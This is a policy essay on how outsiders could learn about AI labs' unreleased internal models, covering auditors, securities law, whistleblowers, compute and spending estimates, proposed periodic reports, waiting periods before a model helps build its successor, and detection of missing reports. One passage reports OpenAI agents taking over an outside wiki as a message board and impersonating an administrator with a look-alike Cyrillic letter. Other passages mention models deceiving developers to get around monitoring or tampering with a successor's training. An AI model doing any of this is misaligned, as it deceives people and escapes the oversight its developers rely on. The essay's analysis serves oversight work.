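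Labs usually take part in these arrangements voluntarily. In September 2026, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Neither deadline concerns publication. An auditor that reports only to a company's managers could discover a hidden advance without outsiders learning of it.

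In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that the public needs to see the evidence itself, at least for now. Financial auditors can write a short opinion because accountants have agreed on how to measure profits and debts. Cotra points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Until there are, other researchers need to be able to examine evaluators' reasoning.

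### Securities law, whistleblowers and leaks

Outsiders learned that Anthropic had met its threshold for faster research because of securities law. The law had this effect partly because Anthropic had already published the threshold and mentioned it to investors. Its original filing said that no current model exceeded the threshold, so the company had to keep that statement from becoming misleading. A company that had never set a threshold would have had less to correct.

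In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, but can sue if the omission makes something the company said misleading. The court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. Other rules require listed companies to report particular facts, but they are meant to protect investors rather than the public. An advance that transforms research at Google's AI laboratory might be too small financially to matter to shareholders in Google's parent company. Private companies have even fewer reporting duties.

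Employees can reveal advances that a company leaves out of its reports. In 2025 METR recommended much stronger protection for whistleblowers, so that the public could trust labs to follow their own safety policies. SB 53 now protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company. It does not protect them if they tell journalists. It also does not clearly cover an engineer who thinks the public should know that a model has doubled the pace of research, because a faster pace is not illegal or, by itself, a specific danger.

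Contracts can also discourage people from speaking. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had alleged in a complaint to the US securities regulator that the company's employment and severance agreements illegally deterred staff from warning officials. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

Leaks have revealed some of the most important news about internal models, including the existence of Mythos. But outsiders can't ensure that a leak happens in time, and leaks are less likely when fewer people know about a model.

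Models sometimes also leave evidence outside the company. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together. On 26 May they began using an administrator's name, in one case replacing a Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public that September. The edits were on someone else's website, but they gave no useful warning until people connected them with OpenAI.

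SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the episode even to officials. When a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the law counts the deception as a critical incident only if it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether a hijacked wiki meets that definition.

### What chips and electricity reveal

A lab can hide a model more easily than it can hide the data centre that runs it. Analysts can measure cooling equipment in satellite images and read applications for building permits and power connections to estimate a site's power supply. If a site has one gigawatt of power and each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, uses two kilowatts, the site can run about 500,000 chips.

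An outsider can't tell from the size of a data center what its chips are doing. The same chips can serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night, and electricity readings don't show which use is under way. A lab that moved half its computing from customers to an internal model could look the same in satellite images.

Financial information helps fill this gap. In 2025 Epoch AI's Josh You used press reports about OpenAI's finances to estimate how it divided about $7 billion of computing spending in 2024. He attributed roughly $5 billion to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. The estimate depended on financial details reaching the press. It also combined different kinds of research and could not show how much of the work an internal model was doing.

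*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) names the distribution of computing power and the number of human researchers as the two measures that outsiders could most feasibly estimate from public sources. If a lab's research staff stopped growing while its computing budget and results grew quickly, AI might be doing more of the research. A hiring freeze could have other causes, so neither measure is convincing alone.

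Observers who counted only chips would probably have missed the acceleration at Anthropic, because METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Estimates of computing power are more useful for ruling out some kinds of advance. For example, a company with only a few thousand chips is unlikely to have secretly trained the world's largest model, though it might have discovered a better method.

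### What labs could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose that labs publish fuller reports on their internal models every 90 days, or sooner if their use of those models changes significantly. They prefer regular reports to sections in system cards because a lab can use a model for years of research without releasing anything that would come with a system card.

Their full list covers what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards are in place and who supervises them. For companies unwilling to answer everything, they picked out four questions:

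- How do internal models differ in ability from public ones in important fields, such as hacking?
- What share of changes to the system for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?

The question about ability is the most useful for a warning. A lab could answer it in a sentence, such as "our best internal model can do week-long research projects that our public models cannot", without explaining how it trained the model. A decline in human review is an early sign of a different problem, because a lab whose researchers no longer check most changes depends more on its models, whatever their benchmark scores.

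Chan and colleagues focus on how much of the research AI is doing. One of their measures is capital's share of research spending, the proportion spent on things like computing instead of people. If a lab spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers, capital's share is 75%. The share would probably rise as AI replaced researchers' work, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive, so they recommend using several measures together. For example, they would be more worried if a lab used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more faults in AI-written work.

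They suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect individual companies, but they could hide a large speedup at one of them. If four equally large labs sped up by 10% and a fifth doubled its speed, the average increase would be only 28%.

METR has also published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Earlier, in March 2025, it suggested that the US government measure how far the leading developers had automated their research and, if circumstances called for it, require them to report large training runs. Officials would then know that a powerful model might be coming before anyone had tested it.

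### Waiting before a model can help build its successor

In late November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a US law on frontier AI. The law would require a company to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to let evaluators work inside the company. Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

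Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones. A government agency could extend it. The waiting period would give society more time to prepare for the next advance, even if it did not reveal the current one.

Using a forecasting model, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated that the rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Lifland supported the idea but wanted a longer wait.

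Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version by itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought this absurdly short. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI might reach a critical level after six more generations of Claude, in which case the six waits would total 12 weeks. Outsiders would also have trouble checking the promise, because they would need to know when training ended, whether the model "advances the frontier", and what staff used it for during those two weeks.

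In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes barring labs from using a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use that model for at least 90 days. A lab could still keep a model private for as long as it liked, but it couldn't use that model to develop the next one. Companies would then have a strong reason to release their best models, and outsiders could test each model before it was used to build another.

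The obvious objection is that criminals could misuse a publicly released model. Patel replies that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use for building more powerful AI. He argues that if a lab's monitoring can't stop a customer from making a biological weapon, it can't be trusted to catch a model secretly tampering with its successor's training.

This is persuasive when the danger comes from the model's own aims, but less so when it comes from the user. A perfectly obedient model could be safe with a few hundred vetted researchers and disastrous with a terrorist. Patel would let labs add safeguards before release, and he uses Mythos and its more restricted relative Fable as an example of how that could work. But the more a lab restricts the public version, the less outsiders learn from it. He also suggests that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research,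 to avoid helping rival countries. People would then learn little from 90 days of public use about the model's ability to do that research, which is the ability they most need to know about.

### What disclosure could cost

Disclosure can help rivals even when it contains no technical details. If a lab reported that it had moved most of its computing to internal research, competitors might guess that the research was going well and shift their own computing too. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which is one reason they would let labs give the most sensitive figures only to regulators and auditors.

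The security objection is stronger for some facts than for others. An attacker who knows exactly how a lab monitors its models can look for a way around the monitoring, and so could a misaligned model with the same information. Knowing that an internal model is good at mathematics would not help either of them much. Sharing secrets with auditors also gives attackers another place to steal them from. In August 2026, METR reported that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

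Labs might also respond to a disclosure rule by looking less closely at their own models. SB 53 requires summaries of "any" assessment of internal risks, so a company can report less by assessing less. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar worry about public reports on how labs govern themselves, and suggest that confidential reviews would make companies more willing to investigate. Requiring specific tests at set times, whatever results the company expects, would address the problem more directly.

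### Noticing what is missing

The missed deadlines and uncollected fines in clinical trial reporting suggest that a duty to report works only if someone can detect missing reports and penalize the failure to file them.

A rough calculation shows how the two conditions fit together. If *q* is the chance that officials notice a missing report, *F* is the fine and *C* is what disclosure would cost the company, a company that cares only about money will report when

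*q* × *F* > *C*.

Suppose that reporting a result would cost a lab $10 million in delays and lost advantage. A single California fine of $1 million would not make the lab report it, even if officials were certain to notice the omission. A European fine of 3% on annual revenue of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, enough to change the decision even with a 1% chance of detection. Damage to the lab's reputation and the risk of lawsuits would add to both penalties. But if officials have no way of noticing the omission, the chance of detection, *q*, is zero and the size of the fine makes no difference.

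Medicine raised *q* by making companies register trials before anyone knew the results. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to make labs add each large training run and internal model to a confidential list before testing it. An official could then ask why a model on the list had no results from hacking tests. The list would miss an advance that came from a better way of using an existing model, so labs would also have to record significant changes in how they used their models.

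Somebody would still have to check that the list was complete. An evaluator with METR's access at Anthropic might find a model that the company had left off, but METR has no power to issue fines. California's attorney general can fine companies but depends largely on what they choose to write. Amodei's outline would bring inspection and enforcement closer together by putting evaluators inside every frontier company and letting the government block internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
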